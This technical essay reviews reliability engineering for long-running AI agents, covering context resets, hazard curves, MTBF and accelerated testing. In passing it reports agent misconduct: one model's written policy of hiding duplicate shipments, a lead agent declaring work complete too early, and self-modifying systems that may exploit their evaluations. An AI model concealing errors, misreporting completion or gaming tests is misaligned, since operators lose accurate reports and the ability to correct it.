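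| Days between resets | Number of resets | Chance of surviving 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 31% |
| 2 | 13 | 51% |
| 4 | 6 | 59% |
| 7 | 3 | 54% |
| 14 | 1 | 36% |
| No resets | 0 | 14% |

Weekly resets are nearly as good as four-day ones, so the operator doesn't need to find the exact optimum. Daily resets are much worse because the 27 handovers cause almost all the failures. The hazard rises so steeply that a single reset on day 14 improves the odds of survival as long as fewer than 62% of resets fail.

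### Software rejuvenation

Engineers have restarted healthy programs on purpose for decades. In *Software rejuvenation*, Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995) described stopping a program gracefully and immediately restarting it in a clean internal state. They recommended restarting a server when it is least busy and restarting a long calculation from a saved checkpoint. Their restart module ran on Unix, and they reported on using rejuvenation in an AT&T system that collected billing data.

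Programs "age" when errors build up while they run, for example when they allocate memory and never release it. *A workload-based analysis of software aging, and rejuvenation* proves that, in a model of such leaks, the failure rate rises as leaks accumulate and settles at a constant level if there are none. An agent's context filling with stale text is a plausible counterpart, but an imperfect one. A program restarts from the same clean state every time, whereas someone has to write new handover notes each time an agent restarts.

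Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi (2000), in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, worked out when to restart a program that moves from a robust state to one in which it can fail. They assumed that a planned restart is quicker and cheaper than a repair, and they minimised cost per unit of time rather than the chance of failure. If the failure rate rises after the program enters the second state, there can be a single best time to wait before restarting. If the rate is constant or falling, the best policy is either to restart as soon as the program enters that state or never to restart.

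Restarting a program as soon as it leaves the robust state can be worthwhile even at a constant failure rate, because the restart returns it to that state, where it cannot fail. But the operator has to notice when the program has left the robust state. For an agent, that would require a reliable warning sign, which an operator may not have.

Rejuvenation also differs from checkpointing, which saves work so that less is lost after a failure. Garg, Huang and colleagues combine the two in *Minimizing Completion Time of a Program by Checkpointing and Rejuvenation*. Agents need both too, since a fresh context is of little use if the last week's files are gone.

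### What a reset leaves behind

The renewal model fails if anything harmful survives the reset. Dohi and colleagues doubted that a repair usually leaves even ordinary software as good as new, and an agent carries over far more. If a vending agent has noted that an order arrived when it hasn't, the agent will try again to restock from an empty storeroom in its next session. Grok 4.7's written policy of hiding duplicate shipments would also survive a reset.

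The outside world doesn't reset either. Suppliers still expect payment, customers remember late deliveries, and a codebase keeps its bad design. A more realistic model therefore has two clocks:

h = h_context(time since the last reset) + h_world(time since the run began)

Resets restart only the first clock, so they don't reduce the hazard that comes from the world. If the world accounted for half of the cumulative hazard without resets in the 28-day example, resetting every four days would raise survival from 14% to only 26%, compared with 59% if resets affected all of the hazard.

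Operators can check whether resets renew the agent by comparing failure rates across cycles. If resets work, the rate in the tenth cycle should match the rate in the first. A higher rate in later cycles means that damage is getting through the handovers or building up outside the agent. Operators have to compare cycles within the same task, because the hardest tasks drop out early and make later cycles look safer.

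### Bad runs and hard tasks

Whether a restart helps also depends on whether frailty varies by run or by task. The table uses the earlier example of an agent whose constant hazard is 1 per hour in half of all cases and 0.01 per hour in the other half. We assume that handovers are perfect and that a restart draws a new hazard if frailty varies by run.

| Outcome | Frailty belongs to the run | Frailty belongs to the task |
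|---|---|---|
| One run lasts five hours | 48% | 48% |
| At least one of two runs lasts five hours | 73% | 51% |
| A run that has lasted five hours lasts five more, without a reset | 94% | 94% |
| The same run lasts five more hours after a reset | 48% | 94% |

If frailty varies between runs of the same task, retrying after a failure is well worthwhile, but resetting a healthy run is a mistake because it replaces a run that has survived so far with a random one. If frailty varies only between tasks, neither kind of restart changes much.

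A falling pooled hazard does not always mean that resets are harmful. Squaring the pooled five-hour survival rate predicts that 23% of runs with a reset at five hours will last ten hours. This is correct if frailty is a property of the run, but if it is a property of the task, the true figure is 45%, the same as without a reset. An operator should estimate the effect separately for each task and then average the results.

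A fresh session also has to leave out whatever made the old run likely to fail. If the agent misdiagnosed a bug in its first hour and recorded the diagnosis as fact, only a restart without those notes gives it a new chance to find the real cause.

### Two experiments with opposite results

In one group of runs, Zhao tested a reset on arithmetic chains by giving Qwen3-8B steps 25–48 as a new 24-step task that began from the correct value at step 24. In each block of six steps, 1.4% to 4.6% of the runs that were still correct went wrong, about the same as in the first 24 steps of an ordinary short task.

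At those rates, roughly 83% or more of the runs would get all 24 steps right. In the ordinary 48-step task from the same experiment, the doubling check implies that at most 40% of the runs that were correct at step 24 got the remaining 24 steps right. The fresh start therefore removed most of the extra risk.

Zhao points out that the new task had shorter lists and that the model's own reasoning about the first 24 steps was no longer in its context. Either difference could explain the improvement. The correct starting value also came from outside the model. A real agent would have to pass on its own value, so any run that was already wrong at step 24 would stay wrong.

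Mittal, by contrast, found that success fell faster with a shortened history than with the full one.

The two results are compatible because a reset can help an agent but can also discard information it needs. In Zhao's chain, a single correct digit held everything the model needed from its earlier work, so a reset lost nothing essential and q was zero. Mittal's agents kept some state and a window of recent turns but lost their earlier reasoning. Trimming the history at every turn is also like resetting very often. A 1% chance of losing something essential at each turn would by itself ruin more than a quarter of 32-turn runs.

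This explanation fits the renewal model, but neither experiment measured q separately. The explanation suggests resetting when the necessary state is small and easy to check, such as after a finished feature passes its tests, rather than at a fixed time.

### How developers keep agents working for days

AI developers have tried both full resets and compaction. In an account of building complete applications with Claude, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared what it took to be its context limit. The company calls this "context anxiety". Compaction did not prevent it, so the scaffold cleared the context between sessions and started a fresh agent from structured notes. The resets kept the model on task but added delay, cost and complexity.

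Claude Opus 4.5 largely lost the habit, and Anthropic replaced the resets with one continuous session with compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as "dead weight" for the newer model. In terms of the renewal model, the context hazard no longer rose enough to justify the reset cost c. A reset interval that suits one model may therefore be wrong for its successor.

The quality of the handover also varies between models. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) gives scores on BrowseComp, a test of web browsing, for three models using compaction. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however large its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Anthropic attributes the improvement to better choices about what to remember, but the newer models may also be better at searching. On a related test, giving Sonnet 4.5 a folder for notes raised its accuracy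 from 60.4% to 67.2%. This comparison is more informative because it holds the model constant.

Anthropic also compared the notes that two Claude models kept while playing the video game Pokémon. After 14,000 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar-like creatures, and was still in the second town. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had ten organised files, including a list of lessons from its failures, and had won three of the game's badges.

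Developers can also train a model to write better summaries. In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cassano and Rush describe how the coding-tool company Cursor did this with its model Composer. During training, Composer summarised its own context as it worked through long tasks, and the reward for the final result also applied to the summaries. On difficult programming tasks, compaction caused half as much error after this training as it did with a carefully written summarising prompt. The summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens instead of more than 5,000.

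If halving that error meant halving q, the 28-day agent above would do best with resets about every three days instead of four, and its chance of survival would rise from 59% to about 69%. Cassano and Rush measured benchmark scores rather than failed handovers, so this is only an illustration.

A model cannot always predict what it will need later, so in *Scaling Managed Agents* Anthropic keeps a complete log of the session outside the context, and the scaffold can retrieve earlier events from it. If the scaffold crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. The log makes some lost information recoverable, but the agent still has to detect that something is missing.

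The longest reported runs combine many short ones. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes Cursor projects that ran hundreds of agents at once. One group spent close to a week building a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code. Another took over three weeks to move part of Cursor's own product to a different programming framework. Planning agents created tasks, workers completed them, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to start a fresh one. Lin thought periodic fresh starts were still needed to counter drift and tunnel vision.

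Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a later version of the system, which ran for a week without human intervention and made about 10 million tool calls. Each worker handled one task, then wrote a note covering what it had done, its concerns, and any departures from the plan. Agents had to rewrite their working notes often instead of adding to them, which makes old errors less likely to persist.

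These measures did not prevent every breakdown. An intermediate version gave the lead agent rewritten notes, automatic summaries and reminders of its goal, but the agent still paused at random, stopped other agents and declared the work complete too early. Lin attributes these failures to the number of roles the agent had to fill, which the final design divided among several agents. New workers also inherited the project's mistakes. The first browser's structure could not grow into a full product, which Lin traces to the original instructions.

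Such a system can run for a week even if no single agent could, because another worker can take over the task when one fails. Lin reports that the rate of errors in the code stayed small and constant, but gives no figures. Even if the rate was constant for the whole project, the hazard could still rise within each worker's run, because new workers keep starting.

According to OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), the company trained the model to work across several context windows by compacting its history each time it neared the limit, and observed a single agent working on tasks for more than 24 hours. This shows that such long runs are possible, but we can't estimate how likely they are without knowing how many runs started and how many failed.

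None of these developers has published survival curves with and without resets, and the models they describe date from early 2026 or before. An operator can make the comparison directly by copying the full state of each healthy run at a chosen age, letting one copy continue with its context and restarting the other from notes. The difference in failures over the next few days includes the benefit of a clean context and any harm from the handover, so the operator doesn't need to know k or q. Detecting an improvement in survival from 80% to 90% would take about 200 runs in each group if the groups were independent, and probably fewer with matched copies.

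## Time between failures, bathtub curves and reliability growth

Reliability engineers often summarise a system's failures in a single average. They use the mean time to failure for something that fails once, such as a light bulb or an agent run that nobody restarts, and the mean time between failures (MTBF) for a system that is returned to service after each failure. MTBF is the total working time divided by the number of failures, so an agent that works for 1,200 hours and fails 30 times has an MTBF of 40 hours.

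The two averages are equal if every restart returns the agent to the same initial condition. If damage carries over across restarts, the gaps between failures get shorter, and the MTBF does not show this trend because it is a single average. NIST restricts the term "hazard rate" to first failures. For a system that returns to service, it uses "repair rate", which means how often failures occur rather than how long repairs take.

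Availability is the share of time that the system is working:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + mean repair time)

With an MTBF of 40 hours and repairs that take two hours, availability is 95%. For an agent, the repair time has to include the wait until somebody notices the failure. If the wait adds 14 hours, availability drops to 71%. An agent that fails every 400 hours and takes 20 hours to restore also has an availability of 95%, but it interrupts its owner a tenth as often.

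### Why the average says little about a typical run

If nine runs fail after one hour and the tenth fails after 991 hours, the mean time to failure is 100 hours, although no run lasted close to 100 hours. The table compares three Weibull curves that all have a mean of 100 hours.

| Weibull shape k | Median | Survive 10 hours | Survive 100 hours | Survive 300 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hazard falls) | 24 hours | 64% | 24% | 8.6% |
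| 1 (constant) | 69 hours | 90% | 37% | 5.0% |
| 2 (hazard rises) | 94 hours | 99% | 46% | 0.09% |

The agent with k = 0.5 is by far the worst choice for a ten-hour job but the best for a 300-hour job. The mean time to failure doesn't show this, because it determines the whole survival curve only if the hazard is constant. Even then, just 37% of runs last as long as the mean.

Khanal and colleagues take MTBF and the formula exp(−λt) from safety engineering, replacing time with task duration. The formula assumes a constant hazard, but they argue in the same paper that the risk rises during a run.

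### The bathtub curve

According to NIST, the failure rate of most products follows a curve shaped like a bathtub. It starts high and drops over the first weeks or months, stays roughly level for most of the product's life, and climbs once the materials wear out. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) writes such a hazard as a sum, here with the symbols changed:

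h(t) = h_E exp(−t/τ) + h_C + h_W (t/η)^(k−1)

The first term represents early failures and decays over a timescale τ. The second is a constant rate of chance failures. The third represents wear-out and grows with age when k is above 1.

A hypothetical agent has h_E = 0.1, h_C = 0.005 and h_W = 0.02 per hour, τ = 2 hours, η = 100 hours and k = 3.

| Hour | Early failures | Chance failures | Wear-out | Total hazard | Runs surviving |
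|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.105 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.042 | 87% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.006 | 78% |
| 50 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 59% |
| 100 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 25% |

An operator who stopped testing at ten hours would see the hazard fall by 94% and miss the later rise. A single Weibull curve cannot fit this pattern because its hazard never changes direction. *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on connected cars, joins several Weibull pieces, with a shape parameter below 1 in the first period (falling hazard) and above 1 in the last (rising hazard).

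An agent's early failures would come from misread tasks and missing passwords. The early hazard would fall as the runs with these problems dropped out.

Chance failures would come from the randomness in a model's output, which is hard to remove. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times with random sampling turned off wherever the model allowed it, and agents that could solve a task still often did not solve it in all five runs. They point to other sources of variation, such as rounding errors and server load.

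However, such errors may not act like the constant term in the formula, because a random error that makes the next one more likely is partly an accumulation of damage. In *Capable but Unreliable*, one tool call off a task's standard path made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off it too.

The counterpart of wear-out in an agent is accumulated state, such as a crowded context, wrong notes or a growing number of open orders, since the model itself does not wear out during a run. Mittal says the hazard accelerates and advises operators to plan for shorter runs than a constant hazard would allow, but the study's accuracy figures are weak evidence of acceleration.

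No published dataset shows all three parts of the bathtub curve in working agents. The closest match is the artificial marshmallow task in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, where two of the eight models had both an early spike in the hazard and a late rise. Across all models, 43% of the agents that took the reward in the first six steps gave impulse as their reason. Among those that took it in the last six steps, 16% gave impulse and 20% gave fatigue.

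This looks like a bathtub curve, but the causes may be different. The experiment gave agents personas with very different risks, so the early drop could come from the riskiest personas leaving. The agents also saw the step number each time, so the late rise may be a reaction to that number. The researchers think the talk of fatigue most likely reflects how people write about waiting.

The hazard of bankruptcy in CEO-Bench, the simulated software company, rose and then fell, which is nearly the opposite of a bathtub curve. To test properly for a bathtub curve, researchers would need long runs with a date and a cause for every failure, so that they could estimate a separate hazard for each cause.

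### The age of a run and the maturity of a product

The horizontal axis of a bathtub curve is the age of one unit, which for an agent means the age of a run. Reliability growth is the improvement in the product itself over time as its developers fix it.

An agent's failure rate can rise over the course of a run even as it falls from one version to the next. Suppose that version 1 fails in 10% of runs on the first day and in 20% of the surviving runs on the fifth, and that version 2 halves both figures. Version 2 is more reliable, but its runs still become riskier as they go on. Restarting a version 1 run resets its risk to the first-day level but does not improve the product. The growth of METR's time horizons from one model to the next is also a change between products.

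The formulas make confusion easy. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* derives the Goel–Okumoto curve, a standard model of software reliability growth, from the steps of an agent run:

m(t) = a(1 − exp(−bt))

In software testing, m(t) is the expected number of failures found by time t, which levels off as developers remove the faults. In the paper's derivation, when failures are rare, the same curve gives the share of runs that have succeeded by a given step, and the agent itself does not improve as the curve rises.

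### Fitting a growth curve to successive versions

Reliability growth modelling began with J. T. Duane, who in 1964 studied test programmes for what the US National Academies describe as relatively complex aircraft accessories. Engineers use it to plan tests, track progress and project future reliability. Duane divided the total test time by the number of failures so far and plotted the result against test time, with both axes logarithmic. The points tended to fall on a straight line, which corresponds to a power law:

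M(t) = a t^b

M(t) is the expected total number of failures across all versions by test time t. The failure rate is its slope, abt^(b−1), which falls over time if b is below 1. The rate has the same form as a Weibull hazard, but the power law describes repeated failures of one product under repair rather than the first failure in each of many separate runs.

NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* gives an example with ten failures in 1,500 hours of testing, at 5, 40, 43, 175, 389, 712, 747, 795, 1,299 and 1,478 hours. Suppose that these failures came from four successive versions of an agent. If r is the number of failures, T the total test time and t_i the time of each failure, the estimates are

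b = (r − 1) / Σ ln(T/t_i) and a = r / T^b

The logarithms add up to 18.6, so b = 9/18.6, or 0.48, and a is 0.29. If the failure rate were constant, they would add up to about 10 on average, and a total of 18.6 or more would occur only about 1% of the time.

| Version | Test hours | Failures | Failures on the fitted curve | Hours per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–100 | 3 | 2.7 | 33 |
| 2 | 100–400 | 2 | 2.6 | 150 |
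| 3 | 400–800 | 3 | 2.1 | 133 |
| 4 | 800–1,500 | 2 | 2.6 | 350 |

The MTBF at the end of the test is T/(rb), or about 310 hours. Dividing the 1,500 hours by ten failures gives only 150 hours, because that average includes the early versions. With so few failures the estimate is rough, and NIST's 80% confidence interval runs from 158 to 549 hours.

The growth slope is 1 − b, here 0.52. NIST's *Duane plots* gives a usual range of 0.3 to 0.6 across many industries, where 0.3 indicates a barely effective programme and 0.6 is close to the best engineers achieve. At a slope of 0.5, halving the failure rate takes four times as much total testing.

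The fit assumes that an hour of testing is equivalent for every version, so the mix of run ages has to stay the same across versions. If the developer tested version 1 in long runs and version 4 in short ones, and the hazard rises within a run, version 4 would look better even if it were identical to version 1.

Counting fixed faults is a poor substitute for measuring failures. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Xingyu Zhao, 2026) cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

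### Why a new model restarts the evidence

The power law model describes a product that improves steadily through repairs. It assumes that the failure rate stays at its last value once repairs stop, according to NIST's *NHPP power law*. Neither assumption covers replacing an agent's language model, which can remove old faults and introduce new ones all at once. Pan and colleagues hold that a change to the prompt, model, tools or workflow can invalidate earlier evidence, so developers should retest whatever the change affects.

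Suppose the developer of the agent above installs a new model and sees no failures in the first 100 hours. If the hazard is constant, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/100 per hour, so the data support an MTBF of at least 33 hours, far below the 310 hours estimated for the old model. Showing that the MTBF is at least 310 hours would take about 930 hours without a failure. Ten copies running in parallel could accumulate those hours in four days, but they would provide no evidence about failures after the fourth day of a run.

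Evidence from an earlier version may still have some value. Xingyu Zhao notes that software engineers have statistical methods for carrying evidence from one version to the next. These methods need a justified view of how similar the two versions are, but a new model may change an agent's behaviour in ways that nobody can list beforehand.

Self-modifying systems make the problem harder. Pan and colleagues propose treating every change an agent makes to itself as a repair. Each change would get its own version number, independent tests and a comparison of failures before and after. A higher score alone would not be enough to show improvement, because the system may have learned to exploit the evaluation.

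### Do these measures suit agents?

Researchers disagree about whether to calculate such figures for agents yet. In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet apply to agents. It is unclear what counts as a failure, since an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route. An agent can also encounter any web page, tool or instruction, so there is no fixed set of demands over which to average a failure rate. Its operating conditions also shift as the surrounding software, data and users change.

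They therefore measure behaviour that researchers can already compare, such as whether an agent gives the same result twice or copes with a reworded request. They expect formal definitions to follow, as they did in software engineering, which began by counting defects. But none of their twelve metrics records when a failure occurs during a run, and they list the survival of long-running agents as an open question.

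They also leave out availability, which they regard as a property of the servers. This is less convincing for an agent in an ongoing role, because a shop whose agent stops selling for three weeks loses three weeks of service even if the servers run well.

In September 2026, Pan and colleagues took the opposite view, arguing that engineers can start with their existing statistical methods if they reinterpret some terms. Failures include unauthorised actions, repairs include retraining the model or tightening its permissions, and exposure may be measured in task-hours or tool calls. Their measures include the time taken to detect and repair failures.

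Public reports of AI incidents can help classify causes, but they cannot give a failure rate without the total hours of operation. Fifty incidents could mean one every 200 hours if the systems ran for 10,000 hours in total, or one every 200,000 hours if they ran for 10 million.

Much of this disagreement disappears once the claim is narrow enough. An operator can measure the MTBF of one version of a vending agent in one shop, given a written definition of failure, but "the MTBF of AI agents" has no clear meaning, for the reasons Rabanser and colleagues give.

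Xingyu Zhao's paper, from November 2026, supports this narrower approach. It keeps the classical concepts but ties every claim to an operational profile, which is the mix of demands that a particular user makes. If O(x) is the chance of failure on demand x and P(x) is how often the user makes that demand, the overall chance of failure per demand is

Σ P(x) O(x)

Suppose an agent fails on 1% of restocking orders and 20% of refund disputes. In a shop where disputes are 5% of tasks and restocking orders are the rest, it fails on about 2% of tasks and has a 37% chance of completing 50 in a row. If disputes are half of the tasks, the figures are 10.5% and 0.4%.

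The 50-demand figures hold only if each demand is independent of the last, which is doubtful in a long run. An agent that handles one refund badly may cause more disputes and so change the profile of demands it faces. Xingyu Zhao presents the approach as a research programme and has not yet validated it as a whole.

### A framework for forecasting failures

The framework in *ADE-PRF* (Liu, July 2026) is meant to predict trouble while agents are running. It combines 20 signals, such as response times and repeated errors, into a "Trust Margin" score from 0 to 100 and forecasts that score eight hours ahead. Over 15 days of operation with six agent profiles, the best forecasting method was off by an average of 1.2 points.

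The method predicted the direction of change correctly 76.8% of the time, but the score fell over eight hours in 76.8% of cases, so always predicting a fall would have been equally accurate. The score is also the framework's own measure, and predicting it is different from predicting a failure. Liu labels the framework's survival curves as hypotheses, and the trial identified only two episodes of degradation, far too few to test the curves.

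## Extrapolating from short runs to weeks of operation

Suppose half of an agent's runs fail within five hours, and its operator wants to know the chance that a run will last a week. The five hours are running time, not a time horizon, which METR defines by the amount of human work an agent can replace.

### From five hours to a week

A week is 168 hours, or 33.6 times the median. If m is the median, one formula covers both the exponential and the Weibull curve:

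S(t) = 2^(−(t/m)^k)

With a constant hazard, k is 1 and the run must survive 33.6 half-lives. Its chance of doing so is 2^(−33.6), or about 8 in 100 billion. With k = 0.6, the exponent is 33.6^0.6, or 8.24, and the chance is about 0.3%. With k = 1.5, the exponent is 195 and the chance is effectively zero. A log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 gives a chance of 1/(1 + 8.24), or 11%.

| Curve | 1 hour | 10 hours | 24 hours | 168 hours |
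|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, k = 1.5 | 94% | 14% | 0.07% | effectively zero |
| Exponential | 87% | 25% | 3.6% | 8 in 100 billion |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 77% | 35% | 17% | 0.3% |
| Log-logistic, slope 0.6 | 72% | 40% | 28% | 11% |

The k of 0.6 is Ord's value for most models. It comes from success rates on tasks of different lengths, so here it is only an example of a falling hazard.

The last two curves are 5 percentage points apart at ten hours but differ by a factor of 33 at a week. If the median were known and one of the two curves were correct, watching about 100 runs for 24 hours would usually show which one. But the hazard may follow neither curve. If it fell along the Weibull curve with k = 0.6 for 24 hours and then stayed constant, the first day's data would look the same, but the chance of lasting a week would be 0.03% instead of 0.3%.

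### The median needed for a month

Operators often start with a target instead. To survive a time t with probability p, an agent with a Weibull curve needs a median of

m = t × (ln 2 / −ln p)^(1/k)

With a constant hazard, 99% survival over 30 days requires a half-life of about 69 × 30 days, or 2,070 days.

| Curve | Median for 90% survival over 30 days | Median for 99% survival over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
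| Weibull, k = 1.5 | 105 days | 505 days |
| Exponential | 197 days | 2,070 days |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 693 days | 95 years |
| Log-logistic, slope 0.6 | 1,170 days | 174 years |

For a 99% target, the curves that gave the best chance of lasting a week need the longest medians. A falling hazard helps runs that have already outlived the median, but it concentrates failures at the start, and the target leaves almost no room for early failures. Nobody could observe a median of 95 years, so such a target is better stated directly as at most one failure in 100 month-long runs.

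### Why short runs cannot replace long ones

With a constant hazard, 300 one-day runs and ten 30-day runs provide the same evidence, because only the total exposure matters. If none of the runs fails, either trial gives a 95% lower bound of 74% on survival to day 30.

With any other shape, the one-day runs show only that the first day's cumulative hazard is at most about 0.01. On a Weibull curve with shape parameter k, the cumulative hazard at day 30 is 30^k times its value at day 1.

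| Assumed k | Day-30 hazard relative to day 1 | Lower bound on 30-day survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7.7 times | 93% |
| 1 | 30 times | 74% |
| 1.5 | 164 times | 19% |
| 2 | 900 times | 0.01% |

Without an assumed shape, the lower bound is zero, because the 300 short runs give no information about day 20, when a password may expire or the agent may lose track of its orders. The ten long runs include day 20, so they support the 74% figure whatever the shape. Short runs can replace long ones only if a daily reset returns both the agent and its surroundings to their starting state.

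Multiplying average success rates per step is a similar shortcut. The average at step 50 includes runs that had already gone wrong, whereas a survival curve needs the success rate among runs with no earlier error. Let p be the average success rate at the next step, R the share of runs with no error so far, and ρ the correlation between succeeding at this step and having made no earlier error. The rate needed is then

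p + ρ√(p(1 − p)) × √((1 − R)/R)

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the last factor grows as R falls, so even a weak correlation matters in long runs. With p = 0.95 and ρ = 0.1, runs still free of errors have a 4.3% risk of failure when R is 90%, but 0.6% when R is 20%. Multiplying 0.95 by itself would therefore underestimate the agent's reliability.

### How long a test has to run

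If the hazard is constant, the zero-failure bound implies that an agent must run for three times its claimed MTBF without a failure to support that claim with 95% confidence.

| Claim | Failure-free running time for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| MTBF of one week | 3 weeks |
| MTBF of 30 days | 90 days |
| MTBF of one year | 3 years |
| 99% survival over 30 days (MTBF of 2,985 days) | 24.5 years |

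A hundred copies of the agent could accumulate 24.5 years of running time in three months. Without the constant-hazard assumption, supporting the last claim requires 299 runs of 30 days each, all without failure. The total time is almost the same, but the operator can no longer divide it into shorter runs. METR estimates that a 99% horizon requires around 300 diverse tasks in each range of lengths, which is close to the 299 runs needed here.

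A good agent can easily fail this zero-failure test. If its true MTBF equals the claimed MTBF, it has only a 5% chance of passing. For an 80% chance, its true MTBF must be about 13 times the claimed value. A longer test that allows some failures rejects fewer good agents. With up to four failures allowed, the test must last 9.2 times the claimed MTBF, but an agent three times as reliable as claimed passes about 80% of the time. The operator has to set the allowed number of failures before the test starts.

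### Accelerated testing

Engineers often test products under extra heat or load, then use the failure times to estimate how long the products would last under normal conditions. This works only if the extra stress brings on the same failures sooner, without adding new kinds or leaving any out. Testers can speed up an agent's test in three ways.

The first is a simulated clock that skips the waiting. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents jobs such as writing a daily news digest while the simulation replayed weeks of real news, market prices and social media posts. On a news-monitoring task, a four-week run with GPT-5.6 luna, an inexpensive model, cost about $5 to $11, so 299 runs would cost roughly $1,500 to $3,200. But if all the runs replayed the same four weeks, they would give little evidence about the next four. A simulated clock also leaves out anything that depends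 on real time, such as server outages.

A one-week simulation would have missed the failure in one run with a Claude Haiku model. The agent wrote its digest normally for a week, slept for three weeks, and then tried to deliver the missing issues on the last day.

Other failures were visible almost immediately. When agents had to predict which Reddit posts would become popular, they often chose at the start how long to sleep between checks and never changed it. One agent that woke every 12 hours scored 5.5 out of 100, compared with 38 for runs of the same model that woke every six hours. Jin and colleagues improved average scores by starting three agents at once and following whichever had done best so far.

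Operators can also predict some late failures from records other than performance. With one combination of memory and monitoring software, agents using Qwen3.7-plus got through only 26% of the planned period on average, because at least one run used up its budget. An operator who tracked spending from the first day could probably have predicted this.

On every task, differences between repeated runs were the largest source of variation in scores, so an operator needs many accelerated runs. Jin and colleagues had only three to six runs for each combination of model and scaffold.

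The second method is to preload a long history. An operator can save the complete state of runs that reach day 20, including their context, notes, files and open orders, and start new copies from there. Watching the copies for one day measures the hazard on day 20 directly. The operator can then multiply the survival rates for successive periods:

S(30) = S(10) × S(20)/S(10) × S(30)/S(20)

This requires some runs to have reached day 20. The saved states should also come from many different runs, since copies of a single state all start with the same mistakes.

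An invented history is easier to produce, but it may lack the mistakes the agent would have made by day 20. The test also has to preserve the size of the whole job. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of an arithmetic chain as a new task, errors dropped to the short-task rate, so such a test would have missed most of the risk late in the chain. With gpt-oss-20b, the failure rate on steps 25–30 was 1.6% in a 48-step chain but 7.2% in a 96-step chain.

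The third method is to increase the workload. An agent that normally handles ten orders a day could process a month's orders in three days at 100 a day. This assumes that failures depend on the number of orders, not the number of days, and that the heavier load does not cause failures of its own. In Mittal's synthetic tasks, success declined with length about as much when all the operations were in one prompt as when they were given one at a time, but it was lower throughout. A test compressed in this way would have underestimated how often the agents succeed.

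### Checking forecasts outside the fitted range

No published study has fitted a survival curve to an agent's short runs and then followed the same agent for weeks. Rabanser and colleagues noted in February 2026 that existing benchmarks covered episodes lasting minutes, and that longer tests would need persistent environments and realistic interruptions. The closest studies compare short tasks with longer ones.

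In Mittal's tool-use task, where agents follow a hidden chain of links, a constant-hazard forecast from short chains overestimates success on longer ones. GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek V3 made no errors on chains of 2 or 4 links. If the hazard per link were constant, each model's success rate at 16 links would be at least 59%, with 95% confidence, assuming about 15 runs at each length, as the published rates suggest. The actual rates were 7%, 13% and 27%, respectively.

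Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, succeeded on 7% of 4-link chains but 33% of 16-link chains, where a constant hazard would predict almost no successes. Something other than chain length must have affected its results. Eight of the ten models Khanal and colleagues tested also beat the constant-hazard prediction, which contradicts a general rule that long tasks turn out worse than forecast.

An exponential forecast can be too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on the length at which the curve is fitted. Under the formula from Raju and Netrapalli, accuracy eventually declines as a power law. In the earlier example (q = 2 and r = 0.0001), accuracy is 98% at length 50. An exponential curve through that point predicts 86% at length 400, but the formula gives 6%. An exponential curve through the 22% accuracy at length 200 predicts about 6 successes in a million at length 1,600, but the formula gives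 4 in a thousand.

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* fits a different formula to repetitive tasks with N outputs:

accuracy = exp(−bN × a^(N−1))

Here b is the basic error rate and a is the rate at which errors build up. With b = 0.001 and a = 1.03, accuracy is 97% at 20 outputs and 15% at 100. An exponential curve fitted to the 20-output result predicts 84% at 100. Unlike the power law, the formula with a and b never levels out. Both formulas describe a sudden drop in accuracy, but their forecasts for much longer tasks differ greatly.

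Zhao cites two October 2026 preprints on high reliability. In one, *Three hazards under one horizon*, posted on 8 October, Pranay Mahendrakar argues that the competing accounts of agent failure describe different levels of the same data. The choice between them hardly affects the trend in 50% horizons, but it affects every forecast at high reliability. Mahendrakar recommends reporting how success rates over repeated attempts vary between tasks, and testing agents on realistic tasks in versions of controlled length.

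Alfredo Merlet Echavarría's *The reliability gap*, posted on 22 October, reports that agents succeed in all four runs half the time on tasks about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than their ordinary 50% horizon. That figure applies to repeating the same task. To complete four different, independently chosen tasks half the time, an agent needs an 84% success rate on tasks of their length. On a log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8, the 84% horizon is eight times shorter than the 50% horizon. An operator planning weeks of varied work should use the calculation for different tasks.

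### What can change after the trial

Even a correct survival curve applies only to the conditions of the trial. A long run may include events that never occur in a short one, such as filing a tax return or a supplier going out of business. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), which extrapolates risks from small evaluations to large deployments, assumes that future queries will resemble past ones. It suggests updating forecasts during deployment, which would also help with long runs.

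Gradual changes in the environment cause a similar problem. Jin and colleagues used one to three test periods for each task, too few to show whether an agent that handled one month's news would handle another's. The provider may also update the model during a run, which can make the earlier failure data obsolete.

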